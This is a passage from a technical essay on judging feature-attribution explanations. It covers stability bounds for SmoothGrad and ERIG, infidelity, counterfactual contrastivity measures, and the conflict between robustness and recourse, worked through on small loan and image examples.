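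They then proved that this shared attribution is Lipschitz continuous. If the model's gradient is never longer than M, the paper gives the Lipschitz constant as at most M / (2σ). The function sin(10x) is a counterexample to that exact number. Its gradient is at most 10, so the bound at σ = 0.1 would be 50, but the smoothed gradient's true constant is about 61. The proof seems to lose a factor of 2, because two averages of vectors no longer than M can differ by up to 2M. The safe bound is

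Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad and C-LIME ≤ M / σ

Doubling the noise width halves this limit, regardless of the number of features. The limit applies to any model with a bounded gradient, even when the smoothed attribution is badly wrong.

In practice, both methods use a finite number of copies. For SmoothGrad, the theory requires four times as many copies to halve the error. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues tested small neural networks on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. About 100 copies were enough for the two methods to agree closely, and SmoothGrad's attributions stabilized at around 200. Both methods needed fewer copies when the noise was narrower, although wider noise gives a tighter theoretical bound.

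Most of those experiments used σ = 1, and the features in the two real datasets also had a standard deviation of 1, so the noise was about as wide as the spread of the data. An average over such a wide region will change little between neighbouring companies. The experiments didn't measure infidelity, so they can't show how much local information the averaging lost.

SmoothGrad is equivalent to C-LIME, which finds the slopes with the smallest squared error over noisy copies of the input. Infidelity is also a squared error, so no attribution has a lower infidelity than SmoothGrad when the test perturbations are normally distributed with the same width as SmoothGrad's noise. Changing the width of the test perturbations changes which amount of smoothing gives the lowest infidelity.

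### A feature that smoothing removes

The next example is a new calculation and doesn't come from any of these papers. Let the model be

h = 0.2·x1 + sin(10·x2)

Over the unit square, x1 can move the output by 0.2, while x2 can move it by 2, ten times as much. The gradient's x1 entry is always 0.2. Its x2 entry is 10·cos(10·x2), which smoothing turns into

10·cos(10·x2)·exp(−50σ²)

Smoothing keeps the shape of this wave but shrinks its height. The table shows the effect, along with infidelity for normally distributed perturbations of two widths, averaged over full cycles of the wave:

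| Attribution | Largest x2 entry | Lipschitz constant | Infidelity, width 0.1 | Infidelity, width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (σ = 0) | 10 | 100 | 0.287 | 5.39 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 0.210 | 2.58 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 0.321 | 1.06 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.387 | 0.988 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.992 |

At σ = 0.3, the smoothed attribution is about 90 times more stable than the gradient, as measured by its Lipschitz constant. But its x2 entry is at most 0.11, below the 0.2 for x1, so it ranks x1, the less influential feature, first at every input.

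Infidelity, measured with perturbations of width 0.1, shows when smoothing erases information. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 improves both stability and accuracy, but further smoothing makes the attribution less accurate until it is barely better than an attribution of all zeros.

For perturbations of width 0.3, infidelity falls with each increase in σ and is lowest at σ = 0.3, where the attribution has lost x2. This trend doesn't show that smoothing worked, because even the best attribution has an infidelity less than 1% below that of the all-zeros attribution in the last row. Perturbations this wide cover several swings of the wave, which no single slope can describe. Smoothing improves so much on the raw gradient only because the raw gradient predicted large changes in the output and was badly wrong.

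This model differs from x + 0.001·sin(1000x) in the size of its wave. Both gradients oscillate, and smoothing removes both oscillations. The wave in x + 0.001·sin(1000x) has a negligible effect on the output, while the wave in this model accounts for most of what the model does. The gradient's instability alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Averaging the absolute values of the gradients would still show that x2 matters. At σ = 0.3, x2's entry would be about 6.4 at every input, far above 0.2. That attribution is almost constant and ranks the features correctly, but it no longer shows whether raising x2 raises or lowers the output.

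### A method built for stability

ERIG, the entropy-regularised version of integrated gradients from Myana and colleagues, gets its stability from a different kind of smoothing. At each step along its path, it splits the change in the output using the weights

w_i = exp((∂h/∂x_i)² / τ) / Σ_j exp((∂h/∂x_j)² / τ)

A higher temperature τ makes the weights more even. Myana and colleagues proved that, for small perturbations, the part of their stability bound that comes from shifting weights falls in proportion to 1/τ. They use τ = 3 in their main experiments.

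The tests covered six image networks on ImageNet, with 50 random perturbations per image. ERIG had the best max-sensitivity, local Lipschitz estimate and RIS on all six, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the measure. Averaged over the networks, its max-sensitivity was about 90 times lower than the next-best explainer's, while its RIS was only about 7 times lower.

Part of that gap comes from scale, since smaller attributions lower the other two measures but not RIS. IDGI, a related method that weights features in proportion to their squared gradients, came second on max-sensitivity. ERIG beat it by a factor of about 90 on max-sensitivity and 11 on RIS, which suggests that smaller attributions account for roughly a factor of eight in the max-sensitivity gap.

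On one network trained to recognise pet breeds, ERIG had the best max-sensitivity of six explainers (0.0064) but the worst RIS (26.0). Myana and colleagues also used gradients to search for the worst perturbations, and ERIG still led IDGI and integrated gradients on all six ImageNet networks. On one of them, EfficientNet, its RIS rose from 1.3 under random noise to 14.2 under the search.

The main fidelity tests add or remove pixels in order of their scores and record how the model's confidence or accuracy changes. ERIG led slightly on ImageNet but trailed by 0.40% on the pet photographs. As Myana and colleagues acknowledge, these tests use only the ranking of the pixels. They therefore can't detect rescaling or show whether a large gain in stability is real.

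The paper doesn't report infidelity, which would test the attribution values. The loan model shows why this matters. With τ = 3 and a zero baseline, ERIG's attribution for applicant a is about (0.32, 0.18), compared with (1, −0.5) for integrated gradients. Both add up to the logit of 0.5, but ERIG gives debt a positive score even though debt counts against the applicant. Between a and b, ERIG's ratio of attribution change to input change is 1.6, lower than the 2.1 for integrated gradients.

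If the perturbation sets either income or debt to zero with equal probability, the infidelity of these attributions is 0 for integrated gradients and 0.47 for ERIG. Splitting the logit equally between the two features gives 0.56, and assigning zero to both gives 0.63. ERIG is more stable here but much less accurate. We can't predict the result for an image network from a two-feature model, but this example shows that completeness and a good stability score don't guarantee low infidelity.

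FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic birds with labelled parts, provides better evidence for ERIG. It adds up the attribution within each part, so the size of the attributions matters as well as the pixel ranking. One of its tests checks whether the parts specific to a class gain attribution when the explanation switches to that class. ERIG scored between 0.948 and 0.985 out of 1 on three networks. An equal split of each class's score would get about 0.5, so ERIG isn't just spreading attribution evenly on those images.

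Myana and colleagues also varied the temperature τ from 0.001 to 1,000. By their estimate, the attribution map kept getting less noisy as τ rose, but fidelity and overlap with the object peaked at intermediate values. Choosing τ therefore raises the same problem as choosing σ.

### Choosing the noise width

When Yeh and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A practical rule is therefore to choose the radius at which infidelity is lowest.

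The first step is to choose the perturbations for infidelity, based on the changes that the explanation's users care about. For the loan model, these might be the changes in income and debt that an applicant could make within a year. The perturbations must be chosen before anyone looks at the scores. If they are normally distributed, the best σ equals their width, so choosing them afterwards could justify almost any amount of smoothing.

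The next step is to compute max-sensitivity and infidelity for the unsmoothed attribution and for a series of increasing noise widths σ, using the same perturbations each time. This comparison requires rescaling the attributions to a common length before measuring max-sensitivity, and using enough noisy copies that repeated runs on the same input agree. Increasing σ is justified only while infidelity falls or stays level within its sampling error. Once infidelity clearly rises, any further gain in stability comes with a loss of accuracy.

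The last step is to compare the chosen attribution with an attribution of all zeros. In the sine example, perturbations of width 0.1 lead to σ = 0.1, where infidelity is 0.210, against 0.394 for all zeros. With a width of 0.3, the best available values are 0.988 and 0.992, so a single slope per feature can't explain the model at that scale. The options are then to explain smaller changes or to use a different kind of explanation.

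## Testing whether the explanation changes when the decision changes

Stability measures compare inputs on which the model behaves similarly. An attribution can also be tested on a counterfactual pair, which is two similar inputs on which the model's decision differs. Counterfactual contrastivity is how much the attribution differs between the two. A constant explainer has no contrastivity, so the test seems to complement a stability ratio well, although some poor attributions can still pass it and some correct ones fail.

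### Building counterfactual pairs

The usual method is to search for the smallest edit that flips the decision. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the search as

minimise λ · d(x, x′) + (1 − λ) · d_H(x, x′), over all x′ that the model puts in a different class from x

Here d is an ordinary distance, d_H is the share of features that differ, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping the edit small and changing few features.

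Applicant a in the loan model has an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5. The nearest point that the lender refuses has an income of 0.794 and a debt of 0.630, which is 0.244 away. Lowering income alone to 0.707 also leads to a refusal, at a distance of 0.293. For any λ below about 0.91, the formula selects the income-only edit. Single-feature edits are more useful for testing explainers because only one feature could have caused the decision to change.

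Another option is to take the nearest real example of the other class. If the lender's records held only a, b and c, a's partner would be c, who has the same income and a debt of 1.2. Real examples are realistic by definition, but they tend to be further away and to differ in many features at once.

For text, people can make the edits by hand. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used some hand-edited examples to study a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An editor can insert a negation, for instance, and keep the sentence natural. But editors aim to change the correct answer, and the model's decision may stay the same, so someone still has to check that it changed.

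When there are more than two classes, the choice of alternative matters too. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a biography that a model labels "dentist". The words that explain why it chose dentist over accountant may not explain why it chose dentist over surgeon. They measure the effect of an edit by the change in

p(chosen class) / (p(chosen class) + p(alternative))

where p is the model's probability. When they removed information about word overlap between the two sentences, the model's preference for "entailment" over "neutral" fell by 0.433, but its preference for "entailment" over "contradiction" fell by only 0.006. This score tracks the model's output and not an attribution, but it shows why a counterfactual pair needs a named alternative.

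### What the attributions do between a and c

Only debt changes from a to c. It rises by 0.7, which lowers the logit by 0.7 and turns the approval into a refusal. The integrated gradients attribution changes from (1, −0.5) to (1, −1.2). The whole change, −0.7, is on debt and equals the change in the logit.

The gradient is (2, −1) for both applicants, so its contrastivity is 0, the same as a constant explainer's. The gradient is still correct, because an extra unit of debt lowers the logit by 1 on both sides of the decision boundary. Multiplying that slope by the 0.7 increase in debt gives the exact fall in the logit. An explainer can therefore have zero contrastivity and still be correct.

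Both attributions have to explain the same score. Many tools explain whichever class the model predicts, and with that setting the gradient would go from (2, −1) for "approve" to (−2, 1) for "refuse", a distance of about 4.5. A constant explainer that flipped its sign with the decision would go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), a distance of 2.8. Explaining h for both applicants avoids this artificial difference. With several classes, the difference between the two relevant logits can replace h.

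The lower bound for complete attributions applies here too, so their entries must change in total by at least as much as the logit. The logits of a counterfactual pair have opposite signs, so the minimum is |h(x)| + |h(x′)|. For a and c this is 0.7, which integrated gradients meets exactly. But if x is close to the boundary and x′ is just across it, the minimum is almost zero, so a small distance between two attributions may only mean that the pair was very close together.

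### Measures of contrastivity

Counterfactual contrastivity has no single agreed formula. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind DFKI's catalogue, sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and related ideas appear under several names. The group for stability under small input changes draws on 19 publications, while the two groups with "contrastivity" in their names draw on two and five. The review notes that few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score.

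The most direct measure is the average distance between the two attributions over n counterfactual pairs:

mean contrastivity = (1/n) · Σ D(g(x), g(x′))

As with max-sensitivity, multiplying every attribution by 100 also multiplies this score by 100, unless D ignores scale.

**Input contrastivity**, as DFKI defines it, is the share of inputs, or of pairs of inputs, that get different explanations. It doesn't use the model's decisions. Applicants a, b and c form three pairs. Integrated gradients gives the two applicants in every pair different attributions, so it scores 1. The gradient scores 2/3 because it gives the same attribution to a and c, the counterfactual pair. With continuous scores, almost any two attributions differ slightly, so the measure needs a threshold for what counts as different.

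**Output contrastivity** keeps the input fixed and compares explanations for different classes. Even here, DFKI lists several set-ups, such as comparing the most likely class with the least likely one or with a random one. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They turned each class's heat map into a yes-or-no label for every atom and computed

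contrastivity = number of atoms whose labels differ between the two maps / number of atoms that either map highlights

In Pope and colleagues' worked example, the two maps together highlight 14 of a molecule's 29 atoms, with no overlap, so the contrastivity is 14/14, or 100%.

Across three molecule datasets and two sets of scene graphs (objects in a photograph and the links between them), Grad-CAM had a contrastivity of almost exactly 100%. The gradient's contrastivity never exceeded 0.8%, although its fidelity was the highest or tied for highest on all five datasets. Pope and colleagues concluded that the gradient was unsuitable for explaining particular classes.

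The way the maps are computed probably explains much of this result. Training a two-class network like theirs pushes the weights for the two classes in opposite directions, so an atom that counts towards one class tends to count against the other. Grad-CAM discards negative scores, which leaves each atom in only one of the two maps. The gradient map combines the positive slopes of all of a node's input features, and the scene graphs have 2,048 features per node. Almost every node has a positive slope for at least one feature for each class, so both maps highlight nearly every node. This would also inflate the gradient map's fidelity, since Pope and colleagues measured fidelity as the loss of accuracy after removing every highlighted node.

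An explainer that ignores the input can also have perfect output contrastivity. In the loan model, the score for "refuse" is −h. An explainer that always returns (1, −1) for "approve" and (−1, 1) for "refuse" highlights income in one map and debt in the other, so its contrastivity is 100% for every applicant.

**The factual and counterfactual subgraph score** applies to explanations that consist of parts of a graph. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* separates two requirements. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) calls an explanation factual if the part it selects is sufficient to produce the same prediction, and counterfactual if removing that part changes the prediction. The score that DFKI describes feeds a factual part F and a counterfactual part C to the model separately:

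score = (KL(original, C) − KL(original, F)) / distance between F and C

KL here is a symmetric measure of how far the model's output is from the original output. A high score means that F preserves the prediction and that a small difference between F and C is enough to change it.

The idea comes from *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), which looks for explanations whose factual part reproduces the prediction well and contrasts strongly with the counterfactual part. The paper keeps these as separate goals because people in its human study were less likely to accept an explanation that did badly on either one. Computing the score involves running the model on the explanation, so an explainer can't raise it just by producing different attributions, as it could with a distance between attributions.

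### ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, proposed relative consistency, or ReCo, which compares different models on the same input. They split the training data into five parts and trained five image classifiers, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they measured the distance between two models' attributions. They put the distance in an "agreeing" set if both models were right and in a "disagreeing" set if only one was right, and discarded it if both were wrong.

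ReCo measures how well a single threshold γ separates the two sets:

ReCo = max over γ of (share of distances up to γ that are agreeing + share of distances above γ that are disagreeing − 1)

A score of 1 means perfect separation. On small colour photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.64, while the gradient and SmoothGrad scored 0.15. Fel and colleagues then trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. On these networks, which had similar accuracy, the gradient's score rose to 0.81 and SmoothGrad's to 0.90. Grad-CAM's score barely changed, and its variant Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.49 to 0.24. The model has a large effect on how contrastive its explanations are.

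The printed formula is flawed because it can give a random explainer an excellent score. Suppose the explainer is random and 900 of 1,000 distances come from agreeing pairs. There is a 10% chance that the largest distance comes from a disagreeing pair, and setting γ just below that distance then gives a score of 0.90 + 1 − 1 = 0.90. A safer version adds the share of agreeing distances below γ to the share of disagreeing distances above it, then subtracts 1.

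Fel and colleagues' distance also works poorly for counterfactual pairs. It is 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation, so if the decision changed and the attribution ranking reversed completely, the distance would be 0 and the explanation would count as unchanged.

The same idea works for a single model if we use an ordinary distance and the safer formula. The agreeing set then contains pairs of inputs with the same decision, and the disagreeing set contains counterfactual pairs. A constant explainer scores 0 because all its distances are equal.

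### Random attributions look contrastive

An explainer that draws new random numbers for every input gets a high mean contrastivity without using the model. If each attribution has two entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average distance between two attributions is 1.77, compared with 0.7 between the integrated gradients attributions for a and c.

Other tests that reward change share this weakness. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) examines Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test and proves that uncorrelated random maps minimise the expected size of SSIM, the structural similarity score common in these tests. This helps explain why some noisy gradient methods do so well, and makes the test a poor way to rank explainers.

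Comparing each counterfactual pair with a same-decision pair the same distance apart identifies the random explainer, because its attributions differ by as much on average when the decision stays the same as when it flips. Running the explainer twice on one input can also identify it, unless it seeds its random numbers with the input and so returns the same noise each time.

Matching the distances is important because counterfactual pairs from a smallest-edit search may be much closer together than randomly chosen pairs with the same decision. Without matching, the comparison would mix the effect of the decision with the effect of distance.

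An explainer with no gap between the two kinds of pair isn't necessarily random, though. Applicants e and f both have an income of 1.5, but e has a debt of 0.5 and f has a debt of 1.2. The lender approves both, with logits of 1.75 and 1.05. Debt rises by 0.7 from e to f, as it does from a to c, and integrated gradients changes by (0, −0.7) both times. This is correct, because the attribution explains the logit, which changes with debt at the same rate on both sides of zero.

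### One fixed explanation per class

Less obviously, an explainer can also pass by returning one fixed vector for each predicted class. Suppose the lender also records the day of the month each application arrived, but the model ignores it. An explainer could return (0, 0, 1) for every approval and (0, 0, −1) for every refusal, attributing each decision entirely to the date.

This explainer is perfectly stable as long as the decision stays the same. RRS, ROS and other measures that compare only inputs in the same class can't detect a problem with it, apart from the usual problem with zero entries. Its attribution changes by 2 between a and c and doesn't change between e and f. It passes the comparison that the random explainer failed, and the single-model version of ReCo gives it a perfect score of 1, even though it never attributes anything to a feature that the model uses.

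Some trained explainers do something similar. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studies systems in which one network selects a few input features and a second predicts the class from only those features. Because the networks train together, the selector can classify the input itself and encode the answer in its choice of features. It might keep the top-left pixel for one class and the top-right pixel for another, whatever their values. If the training objective penalises the number of selected features, the best solution is a code of this kind that uses a single feature.

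*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that this kind of explanation can also pass a benchmark meant to detect it. The benchmark, EVAL-X, tests whether a separate model can recover the prediction from the selected words. The paper's explanations used only the model's predicted label and the words' statistical association with that label. On film reviews, ten selected words gave an accuracy of up to 83.7%, above the benchmark's cutoff for detecting a code. Some of these words may well have influenced the model, since a word such as "terrible" is strong evidence of a bad review, but the method could not detect whether they had.

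### Checking where the change falls

One way to catch the class-constant explainer is to look at which entries changed. The following score is a simple version of this placement check and doesn't come from any of these papers:

placement = Σ |g_i(x′) − g_i(x)| over the edited features / Σ |g_i(x′) − g_i(x)| over all features

Placement is 1 if the whole change in attribution falls on features that the edit touched, and 0 if none of it does. It is undefined if the attribution doesn't change. An edit that touches every feature always gives a placement of 1, so the check only works with sparse edits.

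The table compares six explainers, with the date as a third feature. The last column shows the change in the logit between a and c that each attribution implies. The true change is −0.7. The implied change is the slope times the change in debt for the gradient, and the change in the sum of the entries for the others.

| Explainer | Distance, a to c (flips) | Distance, e to f (same decision) | Placement, a to c | Implied logit change |
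|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.7 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Random (average) | 2.26 | 2.26 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One vector per class | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Copy of the input | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The explainer that uses only the decision is the only one whose distance is larger when the decision flips. It does poorly on placement, but an explainer that copies the input gets a perfect placement score, because the copy changes exactly where the input does. Both do poorly in the last column, which is a small fidelity test. Infidelity serves the same purpose over many perturbations. The last column is also the only one that distinguishes the correct gradient from the constant explainer.

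An attribution can be correct and still have low placement when features interact. In the model h = x1·x2 − 0.5, lowering x2 from 1 to 0.2 with x1 fixed at 1 moves the logit from 0.5 to −0.3 and flips the decision. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline splits the product evenly, so it goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.1), and half of the change falls on x1, which wasn't edited. The gradient goes from (1, 1) to (0.2, 1), so all of its change falls on x1 and its placement is 0, the same as the class-constant explainer's. Both attributions are right, because x1 matters less when x2 is small. A low placement score is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, but it doesn't prove an error.

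One way to avoid this ambiguity is to attribute the change in the logit directly to the differences between the two inputs. If integrated gradients uses the original input as its baseline and the edited input as its endpoint, unedited features get an attribution of exactly zero. In the example above, the attribution is (0, −0.8), which matches the fall in the logit. This method no longer tests whether two separate explanations differ, but it clearly explains why the decision changed.

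*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does something similar inside language models. The researchers train a module on counterfactual pairs to edit the model's internal representation of each token, so that the model behaves as it would in the counterfactual case. They divide the effect among the edits using integrated gradients with 16 steps. To test the attributions, they remove one edit at a time, rerun the later layers, and compare the measured effect with the attribution. This checks whether each edit matters as much as its attribution implies, which the distance between two attributions can't show.

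A related score compares the edit with the attribution of the original input alone. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, take the five features with the largest SHAP scores and calculate the share of their total importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. They call this completeness, which is unrelated to the property of the same name that attributions add up to the output. Applicant a's SHAP attribution is (1, −0.5, 0), so the edit that produces c covers only a third of the importance.

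That low score isn't a fault in either the attribution or the counterfactual. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) argues that counterfactuals show which features are necessary for a decision, while attribution methods tend to focus on which are sufficient. For example, raising the applicant's debt is one way to lose the loan, even though income contributed more to getting it.

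### Unrealistic counterfactuals and people's judgements

The smallest edit that flips a decision may not resemble any real case. Sokol and colleagues note that such edits often look more like adversarial examples than useful explanations. In an image, the edit may be a faint change to thousands of pixels. A faithful attribution might respond strongly to it, but this would show how the model handles inputs that never occur. Checking whether the response falls on the edited pixels would also be useless, because the edit changes almost all of them.

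Sokol and colleagues list further properties of a good counterfactual, such as being plausible and clearly belonging to its new class. They measure these properties using the uncertainty of a group of models trained for the same task. If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for refusal, their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement, which suggests too little data near that input. If both models give 0.5, they agree completely, and the uncertainty comes from overlapping classes. A tester can discard counterfactuals with high uncertainty of either kind. But this can miss unrealistic inputs, because linear models become more confident far from the decision boundary even where there is no data.

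DFKI's *Output Similarity* entry describes a simpler filter, which keeps a counterfactual only if its model output is close to that of at least one real training example of the target class. In the loan model, this would usually reject points exactly on the boundary. A counterfactual must also change the prediction, and DFKI lists the share that do as a separate metric.

Liedeker and colleagues searched for a counterfactual for every test case in datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and found one for only 42% to 50% of the cases in each. A contrastivity score based on those pairs of inputs and counterfactuals would leave out at least half of the inputs, possibly those where the model is most certain.

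They also tested whether the usual quality metrics for counterfactuals match people's judgments. They showed 85 counterfactuals to 167 participants, who rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The seven metrics included the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the SHAP-based score described above. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31). The trust score measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

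The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated with the ratings at between −0.38 and −0.64, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. However, participants used a scale where 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes. For obesity, some correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none were significant.

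Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average every kind predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, with correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also tested ratings of counterfactuals, not attributions. Still, the results mean that good scores for closeness or sparsity aren't evidence that people will find a counterfactual convincing.

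### Baselines for language models

Language models add another problem, because they sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the gender-swap result is little evidence of gender bias.

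Every edit to a text changes both its meaning and its wording. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The share matters because, on one medical question, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

They used this paraphrase baseline to recheck a study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and all 5 involved adding colourful language to prompts for the smaller of two models. Comparing against repeated runs of the unchanged prompt wasn't strict enough. In that comparison, 14 of 24 effects could be distinguished from noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared against the paraphrase baseline.

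The method can still detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. A non-significant result doesn't prove that gender has no effect, since the medical datasets were small and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too strict.

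Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to answers, but it also works for testing the contrastivity of attributions. For each prompt, a tester can measure how far the attribution moves after the targeted edit and after a paraphrase of matched length, then test whether the targeted edit moves it further on average. The tester can also compare paraphrases that happen to flip the answer with paraphrases that don't. Because both are the same type of edit, a larger change in the attribution when the answer flips is more likely to reflect the change in the decision.

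Counting only flipped decisions can miss real effects. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent bias. But the model's scores typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. A test restricted to pairs in which the decision flips would discard nearly all the biographies in which gender had an effect.

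## Why stability and sensitivity to decisions pull against each other

For some models, no explainer can pass an evaluation that sets one threshold for stability and another for responsiveness to decisions. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for explanations that offer recourse, meaning that they tell people what to change about their input to get a better decision.

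The paper calls an attribution robust if it is a continuous function of the input. Continuity is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz bound, so the impossibility result also rules out Lipschitz attributions.

The other requirement is recourse sensitivity. Suppose a person can change their input by a distance of at most δ and wants a particular improvement, such as an approval or a higher score. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can get that improvement, the attribution points in a direction that achieves it within δ. If several directions work, it can point in any of them, and if none works, it can be anything. Its length doesn't matter, except that it can't be zero when the person needs to change something and a change within δ would work.

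### Two ways out of a refusal

Suppose a website uses a model to accept profile pictures only if the background is much lighter or much darker than the person. Let x be how much lighter the background is, and let the model's score be x² − 1, so the website rejects pictures with x between −1 and 1. Users can change x by up to 1.5.

At x = −0.8, darkening the background by 0.2 is enough, while lightening it would take 1.8, which is more than the user can change. The attribution must therefore be negative. At x = 0.8, it must be positive for the same reason. Users can fix every refused picture in between, so the attribution can't be zero there. A continuous function can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so no attribution for this model is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

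Fokkema and colleagues use the same argument for inputs with any number of features, by building a suitable model along a line through the input space. They assume only that the person has room to move along that line, and that the improvement is neither impossible nor already achieved at every input. They prove only that some models behave this way, but a model as simple as a quadratic function of one feature does.

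Explainers that are always continuous must therefore sometimes fail to provide recourse. For the score x², SmoothGrad returns 2x. This is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the score. Fokkema and colleagues also tested several explainers on a model that screens profile pictures. Darkening the background of one refused picture would have changed the decision, but SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel an attribution of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative attribution, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive one. Following any of these attributions would have left the model's score unchanged.

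Integrated gradients also has a problem that continuity doesn't explain. For the model e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak. It correctly measures how far the output is below its baseline value, but its sign can't show which way to move x to lower the output, because that direction is left on one side of the peak and right on the other.

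Counterfactual explanations have the opposite weakness. The change that takes a person to the nearest accepted input always provides recourse, but it can differ sharply between nearby inputs. In the picture example, the change is −0.99 at x = −0.01 and 0.99 at x = 0.01, which gives a stability ratio of 99. The ratio grows without limit as the two pictures get closer together.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the jump. An explainer could return x for every picture except the one at x = 0, where it returns 0.001. This attribution always points in a direction that works, and its only jump would barely affect max-sensitivity. But a score of 0.001 could mislead users into thinking that brightness hardly matters. If the attribution has to give the actual change needed, the jump is at least 2. The amount of stability lost by providing recourse therefore depends on whether users need only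 a direction or also an amount.

### Where an explainer can have both

The conflict disappears from the picture example if users can change x by at most 0.5. Nobody can then fix a picture with x strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the attribution may pass through zero there, and returning x as the attribution meets both requirements. Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for a single feature. Roughly, the people who have recourse must split into those told to move left and those told to move right, with a gap between the two groups.

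With more features, both properties are possible if every refused input has exactly one nearest accepted input. This always holds when the accepted region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear models meet this condition. The loan model, h = x1² − x2, doesn't have a convex approval region, but each refused applicant still has a single nearest approval as long as income can't be negative. Applicant c, with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.2, would reach it by raising income by 0.079 and cutting debt by 0.036. These amounts vary continuously with the applicant's income and debt.

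Recourse sensitivity differs from counterfactual contrastivity because an attribution can provide recourse without changing between inputs. For a linear model with no limits on which features people can change, the gradient is constant and points directly toward the nearest approved input. Even for the loan model, an explainer that always returns (1, −1) gives applicant c a route to approval if c can move a distance of 0.1. This explainer fails if c can move only 0.09, although following the gradient would still work.

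When a user could change the model's decision by moving in either of two directions, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the directions that work instead of choosing one. Another option is to explain a different feature. In the picture example, this could be the contrast between person and background, which users always need to increase. If neither option is practical, they would put recourse ahead of robustness, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They also warn against dismissing the jumps as rare, because people with similar inputs around each jump get very different advice.

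### Stability and sensitivity in the spectral study

In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) measure a related tension between smooth attributions and attributions that distinguish between classes. For a single input, they compute the attribution for every class and divide each one by the sum of its entries. The normalized attributions form the columns of a redistribution matrix, which has one row per input feature. Each column shows how a class's score is shared among the features.

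Multiplying this matrix by a list of class scores gives the combined explanation for those scores. Its singular values, σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …, measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ1 is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If the scores change by some amount, the explanation changes by at most σ1 times that amount. A small σ1 therefore means a stable explanation, and the study measures stability as 1/σ1.

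A matrix that shares every class's score equally among all the features has the smallest σ1 possible for a matrix whose columns sum to 1. With 784 pixels and 10 classes, it is about 0.11. But all the columns are identical, so every singular value after the first is zero, and the explanation can't show why the model chose one class over another.

To reward differences between classes, Maess and colleagues measure sensitivity as the combined size of all the singular values, and multiply it by stability. The result is the stability-sensitivity metric:

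SSM = √(σ1² + σ2² + … + σK²) / σ1

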